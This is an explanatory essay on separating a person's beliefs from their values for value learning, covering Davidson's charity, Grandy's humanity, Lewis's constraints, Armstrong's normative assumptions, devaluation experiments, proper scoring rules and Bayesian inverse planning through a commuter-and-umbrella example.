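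Davidson's main argument for charity is that errors make sense only against a background of true beliefs. In an example from Siantonas, someone says there is milk in the fridge. We can take them to be wrong about the milk only if they are right about many other things, such as fridges being cold. Davidson took this so far that he doubted anyone had ever really believed the earth was flat. Siantonas replies that Aristotle named people who believed it, and that he argued against them.

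Davidson later added desire to the problem. In his account, people choose an action based on how much they value its possible consequences and how likely they think those consequences are. An interpreter therefore has three unknowns, belief, desire and meaning, and cannot define any of them in terms of the others. Davidson proposed starting with which of two sentences a person would prefer to be true, because an observer could detect this without knowing any of the three. Jeffrey's decision theory suited this approach because its agents have preferences among propositions.

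Charity about beliefs excludes very little in the commuter's case. It rules out someone who loves getting wet and thinks umbrellas soak the people under them, but the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are compatible with true beliefs. It also cannot separate the negated pair from the sensible one, because both contain the same false belief. But Davidson's charity covers values too. The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, quotes his aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". By our standards, a lover of the good does not long to be soaked or value carrying umbrellas at 60% for its own sake, so this part of charity excludes all four absurd pairs.

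The trusting explanation is not ruled out, and the principle of charity is a reason to prefer it to the sensible one, because it involves no false belief. A helper who accepted the trusting explanation would repeat the commuter's mistake on the 15% mornings.

### Humanity

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to people what the interpreter would think and want in their place, including the mistakes. Suppose Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man he is looking at isn't a philosopher, but a man drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight, is. An interpreter who tries to make what Paul says true should take him to mean the man in the garden. That is clearly wrong, since in Paul's place we wouldn't know about the man in the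 garden and could easily misjudge the one in front of us.

This principle can favour the sensible explanation when the observer knows about the commuter's past. Suppose the commuter grew up with a forecaster who doubled every figure. In their place, we would probably halve forecasts too, so the false belief counts in favour of the explanation that includes it. An observer who knows nothing about the commuter's past would still find the trusting explanation at least as good.

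Charity and humanity are closer than this contrast suggests. *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* (2008) argues that Grandy's criticisms succeed against the philosopher W. V. Quine's version of charity but not against Davidson's refined version. Davidson came to speak of optimizing agreement instead of maximizing it, and he allowed for understandable errors.

The principle of humanity gives wrong answers about people with unusual tastes. Suppose another commuter enjoys rain, gains 2 from getting wet and leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast is 60%. Most observers hate getting wet, so they would conclude that this commuter had forgotten the umbrella or missed the forecast. A helper who packed one would turn an expected gain of 1.2 into a loss of 1. The helper could correct the mistake by treating the principle as a default assumption and dropping it when the commuter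 heard the forecast, removed the umbrella and walked home slowly.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances, and must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He suggests six constraints on the answer. Four of them concern language:

- Karl and the people he talks to mostly try to speak truly.
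- The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones.
- What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
- His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The other two matter more for the commuter. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, his actual behaviour should be the option, or one of the options, with the highest expected utility. Lewis's version of charity allows Karl's opinions to differ from ours if his life has been different. Write $E$ for a person's lifetime of evidence, $B$ for their beliefs and $D$ for their desires. There should be one method of learning $M$ and one set of basic values $V$ such that

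$$M(E_{\text{ours}}) \approx B_{\text{ours}}, \qquad M(E_{\text{Karl}}) \approx B_{\text{Karl}}$$

$$V(B_{\text{ours}}) \approx D_{\text{ours}}, \qquad V(B_{\text{Karl}}) \approx D_{\text{Karl}}$$

The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects how people learn and what they like. For example, Karl may have learned to enjoy raw eel.

Rationalization excludes the anti-greedy and negated pairs, because in both the commuter picks the worse option. It allows the greedy pair, which makes every choice perfectly rational. Read literally, it also allows the indifferent pair, because options that are all worth zero tie for the highest expected utility. Charity has to exclude these two pairs, because no beliefs would lead someone with roughly our basic values to want nothing, or to want exactly this pattern of umbrella-carrying for its own sake.

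Lewis later revised the theory. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the 1974 constraints require an interpretation to fit Karl's actual evidence and behavior, but leave out much of what he would have done after different evidence. In the later version, probabilities $P$ and utilities $U$ fit an agent if, after any evidence $e$ the agent might receive, the agent would maximize expected utility according to $U$ and the updated probabilities $P(\cdot \mid e)$. An interpreter can then distinguish the rain-hater from the pessimist even before either of them hears the forecast.

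Fit alone still leaves many possible interpretations. The redescribed rain-hater, who expects rain half the time even after a forecast of 0.2, fits as well as the original. Lewis therefore added his own "principles of humanity", which favour reasonable methods of learning and intelligible desires. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. If the commuter has seen the forecaster's good record, these principles count against the redescription.

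Rationalization gives wrong answers about forgetful people if it is applied strictly to every act. It implies that a commuter who leaves an umbrella on the kitchen table before a storm either expects a dry day or doesn't mind getting soaked. Lewis avoids this by asking only for a reasonably good fit over a person's behaviour as a whole. But several interpretations may fit about equally well, each violating a different constraint, and Lewis accepts that in such cases there is no fact about which one is right. He suggests the desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. In that case, there would be no answer for a helper who wants to know whether the thief's stealing reflects a value or a mistake.

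In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also gave up interpreting Karl in isolation. Suppose a certain state of a mass-produced calculator means that a particular number is in register 17. The state means the same thing in a defective calculator, even if it has unusual effects there. Similarly, an injured commuter might walk into the rain whenever they were in the state that makes other people take shelter. On Lewis's view, that commuter would still want to stay dry. This rules out the negated pair even for someone whose behaviour fits it, provided the observer can identify the state and knows which group of people to compare the commuter with.

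### Do these principles discover beliefs and values or define them?

All three are normative assumptions in Armstrong's sense, because checking them requires using them. To confirm that most of Kurt's beliefs are true, an observer must first know what he believes, and the observer used charity to find that out. The same problem applies to Quine's version, which looks the most like an ordinary empirical claim. He held that beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker, but estimating how often people are silly requires having already interpreted some of them.

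The defenders of these principles disagree about their status. Quine and Grandy mainly offer advice to translators. Grandy defends the principle of humanity on the practical grounds that translation should help us predict what people will do, and we can't predict anything from bizarrely connected beliefs and desires. Davidson holds that charity is part of what interpretation is, so an interpreter cannot choose to do without it. Elliott reads him as an interpretationist about both beliefs and desires, so that the principles define both. Siantonas, however, finds Davidson more concerned with how we know what people mean.

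Lewis asks of the facts about Karl, "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how we could discover them. He thought beliefs and desires were real inner states that cause behaviour. Common-sense psychology defines which states count as beliefs and desires, and his constraints are an attempt to write that psychology down. The scheme that best satisfies the constraints for Karl's kind is therefore correct by definition.

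Lewis can therefore reply to the impossibility theorems that if two very different interpretations were proved to satisfy every known constraint perfectly, we had not yet found all the constraints. The theorems cannot refute this position, since they assume almost nothing about people. But the position is little use to someone programming a helper, who needs the missing constraints written out. A definition of Karl's desires also cannot show that a helper should serve the desires that fit the definition.

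### Regret and lies

Armstrong looked for assumptions that a machine could use. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he discusses anchoring, in which bidders' social security digits influence their bids. He asks why people are so sure that this is a bias and not an odd kind of value, such as liking to pay prices that resemble one's number.

His 2017 post *Normative assumptions: regret* suggests using regret as evidence. It assumes that when people regret an action, another action would have been better by their own reward function. (Regret here means the feeling, not the measure of how badly a policy does.) Most bidders who learned how the digits had affected their bids, for example, would presumably wish they had bid less. Without this assumption, an expression of regret is only more behaviour, which an indifferent planner can produce as easily as umbrella-carrying.

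Suppose the commuter learns that the forecaster never exaggerates, and then says "I should have taken it on the 15% mornings" but remains content with the choices on the 60% mornings. This counts against the greedy, indifferent and trusting explanations, which imply that leaving the umbrella behind was no mistake. It also counts against the negated pair, under which the mistakes were on the 60% mornings. Under the anti-greedy pair, every choice is a mistake, so excluding it requires the further assumption that choices people remain content with are not mistakes. The observer can then conclude that $0.15L > 1$, so $L$ is above about 6.7, but not that $L$ is 10.

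People also regret good decisions that turn out badly. On a morning with a 5% chance of rain, going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.5 and is the right choice, but one time in twenty the commuter gets soaked and wishes they had carried it. An observer who takes that regret as evidence of a mistake will conclude that $L$ is above 20. Asking how the commuter feels about the decision before the weather is known would avoid this error. It would not help with people who never regret a harmful habit, or who regret a harmless one because their family disapproves.

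Another of Armstrong's posts, *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), argues that if people can lie about what they value, they must have some idea of their values for the lie to contradict. Suppose the commuter tells a boss who loves hiking, "I adore getting soaked," while wincing and looking away. If this is a lie, the negated pair is wrong. But a lie rules out only the value the speaker claims to have. Someone who wanted nothing at all would also be lying in saying this, so the indifferent pair is still possible.

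This evidence depends on recognizing lies. Wincing may be a sign of lying or of shyness, and we can learn which only if we already know what some of the people who winced really wanted. Self-deception is a harder problem, because a person who sincerely denies caring about status shows no signs of lying but may still care about it a great deal.

### Reading the agent's program

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, though he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls.

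Alice might want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the probabilities of the cards. Or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand by how confident he seems. In this round, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other. Both are normal human motives, and Alice acts rationally in either case, so we can't use Rationalization to choose between them.

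We could try to settle what Alice wants by reading her program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. A reader would infer that she wants money in the first case and Bob in the second. This inference assumes that the parts of a program represent what they appear to represent. The assumption excludes explanations whose parts do not appear in the program, but a variable labelled "chance of winning" might track the chance of losing, which would reverse the conclusion. States in a human brain have no labels. Another option is to watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that behaviour would also require normative assumptions.

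### Partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for building a person's utility function from partial preferences. The physicist Charlie Steiner summarizes it in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. A partial preference is a simple judgement that A is better than B, stored with the mental model the person was using when they made it. Some partial preferences are about other preferences, such as a wish to care less about comfort. The procedure sorts the preferences into levels and works down from the most abstract, and the results at each level change how it combines the rest. The result is a utility function over whole histories of the world.

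Suppose the commuter imagines attending one meeting in wet clothes and another in dry clothes, and thinks the dry one better. The assumption is that a person's ranking of outcomes within their own picture of the situation is part of what they value. The ranking doesn't depend on the probability of rain, because the commuter imagines each outcome as certain. This ranking counts against the negated pair. The other absurd pairs also fail, because the commuter has preferences, and these are about wet clothes rather than a pattern of umbrella-carrying.

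The mental model can be false, though. If the commuter imagines catching a cold from the wet clothes, the ranking already contains a mistaken belief about illness. That is a reason to store the model with the preference, but someone still has to identify and correct the model.

Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty lies here. To extract both a preference and the model behind it, an AI may already need a general ability to interpret people. It must then translate the preference into its own description of the world. "I want to stay healthy" and a detailed description of working organs may lead to the same actions today, but with better technology, someone who wants health might happily replace an organ that the detailed description would require them to keep. Steiner also distrusts the abstract levels, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an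 AI acted on them. A commuter who says comfort should never count probably doesn't mean it, and a procedure that starts from the most abstract level could erase most of their other preferences.

A commenter replied that an AI could find every plausible way of extending a person's judgements to new cases, then ask the person about the cases where these methods give different results. Steiner responded that people give unreliable answers about unfamiliar situations, sometimes to protect their self-image. The questions would help most with ordinary choices like the commuter's, where people know the outcomes well.

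### Mistakes in economics and the inner rational agent

Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose, "under the maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality", as Kőszegi and Rabin put it in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007). For the commuter, this hypothesis leads to the trusting explanation. Their *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) discusses actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. An observer who adds an assumption about tastes can identify such mistakes from choices.

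For example, suppose the commuter prefers more money to less and values a prize equally in any weather. On a 60% morning, they would swap a ticket that pays 10 if it rains for any sure gain above 3. They therefore put the chance of rain at 0.3, so the trusting explanation is wrong. The assumption about prizes fails for Aumann's Mr. Smith, who would value money much less if his wife died.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that even if people were perfectly rational, their choices alone could never reveal which situations make them better off, however much data an observer has. People choose among the options within a situation. A commuter can't choose between a rainy world and a dry one, so their choices cannot show which they would be happier in.

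In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole search for preferences behind mistakes. Many behavioural economists treat departures from rational choice theory as errors and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. The three economists argue that this "purification" assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and that psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent.

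Suppose a commuter facing a 12% chance of rain takes an umbrella if it hangs by the door, but not if it is in a cupboard two steps away. They have no false belief, and may see no error in either choice. If removing every error still leaves two answers, there is no hidden preference to recover. The same objection applies to the planner and reward model, which puts a reward function inside a faulty planner. It applies less to Armstrong's research agenda, which builds a utility function from conflicting pieces and doesn't need to find an existing one.

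The objection is weaker when people accept the correction. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and then let them reconsider any choices that broke those axioms. Many changed their choices to fit. They could have abandoned the axioms instead, so calling the original choices mistakes relies on their own judgement rather than on an imagined inner agent. It still assumes that their later judgement is better, which the earlier experiments on the Allais paradox give some reason to doubt.

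A helper can combine these assumptions, since they go wrong about different people:

| Assumption | What it rules out | What it leaves | Whom it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's charity | All four absurd pairs, if it covers values as well as beliefs | The trusting explanation, which it favours | People with understandable false beliefs |
| Grandy's humanity | All four absurd pairs | The trusting explanation, unless the person's past explains the false belief | People with unusual tastes |
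| Lewis's constraints | Anti-greedy and negated pairs by Rationalization, the other two by charity | Several interpretations that fit about equally well | Forgetful people, if applied to every act |
| Regret shows a mistake | Greedy, indifferent, negated and trusting explanations | The anti-greedy pair, unless contentment shows a choice was right | People who regret bad luck or never regret bad habits |
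| A lie contradicts a real value | The value that the liar claims | Every other value, or none | Shy people and people who deceive themselves |
| A program's parts mean what they seem to | Explanations whose parts are not in the program | Readings that reverse what a part represents | Anyone whose brain states observers mislabel |
| Partial preferences are values | All four absurd pairs | Conflicts between a person's preferences | People who picture the outcomes wrongly |
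| Money is worth the same in every state | The trusting explanation, using bets | How good the states themselves are | People like Mr. Smith |

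## Separating the two by experiment

Besides making assumptions about an agent, an observer can change its situation and see how its behaviour changes. New evidence should change the agent's beliefs but not its final values, while a change in what an outcome is worth should do the reverse.

Either kind of change can distinguish the rain-hater ($p = 0.2$, $L = 10$) from the pessimist ($p = 0.5$, $L = 4$). The forecast of 0.2 changes the pessimist's belief. A friend could change how bad getting wet is by leaving dry clothes at each commuter's office, which would reduce $L$ to 3 for both. The table gives the expected loss from going without an umbrella. A commuter carries one when that loss is above 1.

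| | Ordinary morning | After a forecast of 0.2 | With dry clothes at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-hater | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Pessimist | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The dry clothes have the opposite effect to the forecast, because the rain-hater leaves the umbrella at home and the pessimist still carries it.

### Giving information and watching choices

An observer can also vary the forecast to measure how much each commuter minds getting wet. A commuter who adopts a forecast of $q$ carries the umbrella when $qL > 1$, so the rain-hater stops carrying it when the forecast falls below 0.1, and the pessimist stops below 0.25. Each switching point equals $1/L$, which gives $L$. The heaviest umbrella each would carry on a morning without a forecast gives $pL$, and dividing by $L$ gives $p$.

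This works only if the commuters believe the forecaster, because someone who halves every forecast switches at the same point as someone who minds getting wet half as much.

It also relies on outcomes having the same value in any weather. Without that assumption, the rain-hater's choices also fit a commuter who expects rain half the time and finds umbrellas more annoying on dry days. The economist Jay Lu found a way to tell such descriptions apart. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), which announces a talk by Lu, lists two assumptions, that the agent is Bayesian and that information affects its beliefs but not its tastes. An observer can then work out both the agent's beliefs and its utilities from its preferences before the information arrives and how often it makes each choice afterwards.

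The commuter example shows why this is possible. Suppose a forecaster announces 0.6 on one morning in five and 0.1 on the others. The rain-hater's probability of rain is 0.2 before the forecast, and afterwards it averages $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. A Bayesian's updated probabilities must average to the starting one, because anyone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate should have lowered it already. In the alternative description, the commuter starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.86 or 0.31, which average only 0.42. That description therefore doesn't fit a Bayesian who knows how often each forecast comes. But a commuter who did start at 0.5 might instead expect to hear 0.6 on 35% of mornings, and an observer who assumed they knew the true frequencies would misread them.

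Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an observer does not need the earlier preferences if they can compare choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. The applications include hiring, loans and medical advice. An employer who keeps rejecting applicants from some group may dislike its members or may believe they would do the job badly. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes using information treatments to separate discrimination based on taste from discrimination based on beliefs. The method may need very many choices, because it depends on how often people choose each option.

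### Changing what a rat's food is worth

Animals can't read forecasts, but psychologists can change how much an animal wants a food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this in three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group this was the food from the lever, and for the control group it was the other food.
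3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They withhold food in the last stage because a rat that pressed and received the nasty food could learn from that to stop pressing.

The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats, whether they had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. Later tests showed that the control rats' aversion was about as strong, so a general effect of illness does not explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever produced this food with their new dislike of it.

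Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson later proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed, which *GOALIATH* summarizes. The agent must show that it knows how the action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Devaluation tests the desire. Experimenters can test the belief by leaving the food as it is and changing what the action does, for example by making a reward less likely after a press than without one.

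It is less clear that devaluation changes a value, because the food might instead become a signal that illness is coming, which would be a new belief. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that tested this. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then became ill once. If the sugar had become a signal, that one illness should have been enough to reduce pressing. Only rats that tasted the sugar again before the test pressed less, which suggests that they first had to find out that it was now disgusting. But Robert Rescorla found that rats could respond less without tasting the food again.

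Balleine and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by having 16 rats perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half of the rats received the injection immediately after drinking the sugar water, and half received it six hours later, when it had much less effect on the sugar's value. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not change the second. An observer trying to measure how much a rat wanted sugar would therefore get different results from chain pulls and lever presses.

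Even the rat's need to taste the sugar water again does not show that a final value changed. If the rat wants pleasant tastes for their own sake, the second drink gave it evidence that sugar water no longer tastes pleasant. The experiment separates what the rat knows about the lever from how much it wants the food, but part of that want may be a belief about how the food tastes.

### Animals and people that keep pressing

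Dickinson reported in 1985 that devaluing the food reduced rats' lever pressing after limited training but not after extended training. The overtrained rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. Dickinson called this behaviour a habit, meaning a response that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. An observer who inferred the rats' desires from their pressing would get them wrong. A helper would make the same mistake with a commuter who picks up an umbrella without thinking about rain.

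He thought that more training produced habits only indirectly. A well-trained rat presses so steadily that it rarely experiences what happens when it presses less, so it loses track of the relation between pressing and food. In support of this, he found that even limited training could produce habits if the rate of pressing had little effect on the rate of reward.

Later results with rats are mixed. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individuals varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation had a clear effect after 16 sessions but not after two or eight, so a failure to respond does not always come from too much training.

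Habits have been even harder to produce in people. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including two with the same task. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three more experiments, which changed what the key did instead of what the reward was worth. People with three days of training adjusted as much as people with less training.

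Many people in the later snack experiments did keep pressing, however little training they had. Some researchers concluded that the task produces habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps because they planned to eat it later or thought that earning more would count as doing well. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, then announced that one of the two would now lose money. Most of the 107 students pressed less for that one, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement. In data from two of the earlier experiments, people were also more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had barely reduced their liking for it.

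So the same pressing could come from a habit, a remaining desire or a false belief about the rules. To tell these apart, the experimenters had to check separately whether the devaluation had worked, so they asked people how much they liked each reward.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

Another approach is to ask people for their probabilities and pay them according to what happens. A scoring rule sets the payment. It is "proper" if someone who wants only to maximize their expected payment does best by reporting what they really believe. The most popular is the quadratic rule. If a commuter reports a probability $q$ of rain, it pays

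$$S_{\text{rain}} = 1 - (1-q)^2, \qquad S_{\text{dry}} = 1 - q^2$$

Suppose the commuter's real probability is $p = 0.2$. An honest report pays 0.36 if it rains and 0.96 if it stays dry, for an expected payment of $0.2 \times 0.36 + 0.8 \times 0.96 = 0.84$. Reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 in either case, and reporting 0 has an expected payment of 0.80. In general, the expected payment is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

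so any error in the report reduces it by the square of the error.

This result assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same whatever happens. If money is worth $m_r$ per dollar in rain and $m_d$ on a dry day, the best report is

$$q = \frac{p\,m_r}{p\,m_r + (1-p)\,m_d}$$

A rain-hater who thinks the probability of rain is 0.2, but values a dollar twice as much in rain because of needing taxi money, should report 1/3. A scoring rule is a set of bets, so like other bets it also fails to separate the two descriptions of the rain-hater's choices. In the alternative description, the probability of rain is 0.5, but everything, including money, is worth 0.4 times as much in rain and 1.6 times as much on a dry day. The formula then gives a report of 0.2, the same as the original rain-hater's.

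An outside stake can have a similar effect even if the agent's utility for money doesn't depend on the weather. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) analyses risk-averse people, for whom an extra dollar matters less the more they have. Such people report probabilities too close to 0.5, because this makes the two payments more equal. If they also receive a bonus when it rains, an extra dollar matters less to them in the rain, so they lower their report to earn more on a dry day. With the paper's example utility function, $-(2-x)^2$, selling umbrellas for an extra 1 when it rains lowers the rain-hater's report from 0.26 to 0.15 and the pessimist's from 0.5 to 0.31.

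If people can also place other bets, their reports can become useless. Armantier and Treich show that a risk-averse person who can also bet on rain at even odds may report exactly 0.5 over a range of beliefs, and vary only the size of the bet with what they believe.

To test these predictions, Armantier and Treich ran an experiment with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The events were rolls of two ten-sided dice, so the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The probabilities people reported were too close to one half, as the researchers expected, and offering a bonus if an event occurred led people to report a lower probability for it. Multiplying the payments by ten made the bias worse, even though the largest payment then exceeded a graduate's usual monthly starting salary. When the payments were imaginary, reports were less biased but also less consistent.

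Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a way to identify a person's beliefs when the value of money to them depends on the outcome. An illness has paralysed a man, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks his recovery is. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she gives him a 0.9 chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he is well, because they can enjoy it together, she gives him a 0.82 chance.

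Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. If he recovers, she won't care which one he had, and the same is true if he doesn't. The observer can therefore offer her bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he stays paralysed. The value of money is the same on both sides of each bet. Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.6 if he recovers and 0.2 if he does not. Her probability of recovery, $x$, must then satisfy

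$$0.6x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.5$$

which gives $x = 0.75$. Bayes' rule then gives the belief she would have without the trial, which is her probability of recovery if he gets the placebo: $0.4 \times 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.6$.

The method still needs the assumption about her values that she does not care about the treatment once she knows the result. As Tsakas says, this is much easier to defend than assuming she does not care about the result, though it would fail if the drug had side effects. Earlier methods recovered the belief only as payments became enormous, so experimenters had to either spend a great deal of money or use hypothetical payments.

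Economists also ask people for their expectations without paying for accuracy, usually as a percentage chance of some event. Charles Manski argues that economists need separate measures of beliefs and choices to estimate how people decide. For example, if a commuter says the chance of rain is 20% and will carry an umbrella that costs up to 2, $L$ must be 10. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has worked on better survey questions about inflation, because central banks try to influence what people expect. A survey without payments avoids the distortions they cause, but gives people less reason to think carefully. The results from Ouagadougou suggest that leaving out payments can be worthwhile when a researcher can average many answers, but is less so when a helper needs to know what one commuter believes.

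### Why experiments do not escape the impossibility result

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem applies even to an observer who has the results of every possible experiment on an agent's behaviour, because the agent's policy already includes how it would respond to every forecast, food and scoring rule. They contrast this with the milder problem of an agent that always acts optimally. Several reward functions may fit what such an agent does in one environment, but watching it in enough different environments can rule out the wrong ones. This method isn't guaranteed to work if the agent may be irrational.

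Under the greedy explanation, for example, a commuter values carrying an umbrella when the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain and leaving it at home when the chance is 15%. Testing the commuter with a 40% forecast would only add another value to the list.

To get further, the observer has to assume that evidence changes how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, but not how much the agent values it. This rules out the greedy and anti-greedy explanations, in which the forecast changes the value of carrying an umbrella even when the weather turns out the same. If the observer also assumes that evidence affects behaviour only by changing beliefs, they can also rule out the indifferent explanation, in which the commuter responds to forecasts without using beliefs about rain.

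Changing the forecast doesn't rule out the negated explanation. A higher forecast could make the commuter expect more rain while they love getting wet as much as before, and they would carry the umbrella because it will spoil their fun. To rule this out, we have to assume that people tend to choose what they expect to be better. Similarly, we can read a drop in lever pressing as a loss of desire only if we assume that nausea makes food less attractive to rats and not more, which nobody doubts but the pressing doesn't show.

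### Does evidence change only beliefs?

For ordinary facts and short experiments, the assumption is plausible. A forecast of sunshine doesn't change how much someone dislikes wet socks. The assumption is less plausible when the information is an argument or a new experience. Someone who reads about farm animals and stops eating meat may have learned a fact about suffering, or may have started to care about suffering they already knew about. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models people whose choice of information affects their utilities as well as their beliefs, partly because people also think about how to evaluate their options.

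Suppose the rain-hater gets caught in a warm shower and finds it fairly pleasant, so $L$ falls from 10 to 3 while $p$ stays at 0.2. They will now carry only umbrellas that cost less than 0.6. An observer who assumes that experience changes only beliefs will keep $L$ at 10 and conclude that $p$ has fallen to 0.06. A helper might then tell the commuter that the chance of rain is really 0.2, and pack an umbrella the commuter no longer needs.

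An observer can make the opposite mistake when an agent's beliefs resist evidence. Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, found that people in an experiment updated their beliefs very differently after good news and bad news, apparently because of how the news made them feel. Suppose the pessimist hears the forecast of 0.2 but still believes the chance of rain is 0.5. They will keep carrying umbrellas that cost up to 2. An observer who assumes they accepted the forecast will calculate $L = 2/0.2 = 10$ and mistake them for the rain-hater.

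The observer could catch both mistakes by adding the sprinkler test. The commuter who enjoyed the shower would pay only 3 to avoid a certain soaking, which shows that $L$ has changed. The stubborn pessimist would pay 4 but will carry an umbrella only if it costs 2 or less, so they must still expect rain half the time. The test would still mislead the observer about anyone who panics when a soaking is certain.

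## Inferring beliefs and values together from observed behaviour

A helper often cannot run experiments and can only watch what someone does. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from this kind of evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, while the inverse problem starts with the policy and looks for the reward. Bayesian inverse planning is a version that keeps a probability for each possible explanation. The observer works through four steps:

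1. List hypotheses, each combining some beliefs, some values and a planner.
2. Calculate how likely each hypothesis makes the observed action.
3. Multiply each hypothesis's probability by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat with the next action.

### A walker and two restaurants

Suppose someone walks past a nearby restaurant to eat at one farther away. They might prefer the far restaurant, or they might prefer the near one but think it is closed. An observer who knows nothing about the walker could assign a probability of 0.25 to each combination of a preference (near or far) and a belief (the near restaurant is open or closed).

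The observer also needs a planner. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which gives an action $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,EU(a')}}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. When $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it picks the best option more often. Suppose a walker who prefers the near restaurant assigns a value of 2 to a meal there, 1 to a meal at the far one and 0 to finding a restaurant closed. A walker who prefers the far restaurant assigns a value of 1 to eating there and 0 to going to the near one. Under every hypothesis, one option is better by 1, and with $\beta = 2.2$ the walker takes it with probability 0.9.

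| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of walking far | After one walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers near, thinks it is open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Prefers near, thinks it is closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Prefers far, thinks near is open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Prefers far, thinks near is closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

The probability that the walker prefers the near restaurant has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.36, and the probability that they think it is closed has risen from 0.5 to 0.64. An observer who assumed the walker knew the near restaurant was open would have put the first probability at only 0.1.

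More walks of the same kind add little. Three of the hypotheses predict them equally well, so the probability of preferring near never falls below a third. But suppose someone tells the walker that the near restaurant is open, the walker believes it, and they go to the far one again. Anyone who preferred near would now do this with probability 0.1, so the probability of that preference becomes

$$\frac{0.357 \times 0.1}{0.357 \times 0.1 + 0.643 \times 0.9} \approx 0.06$$

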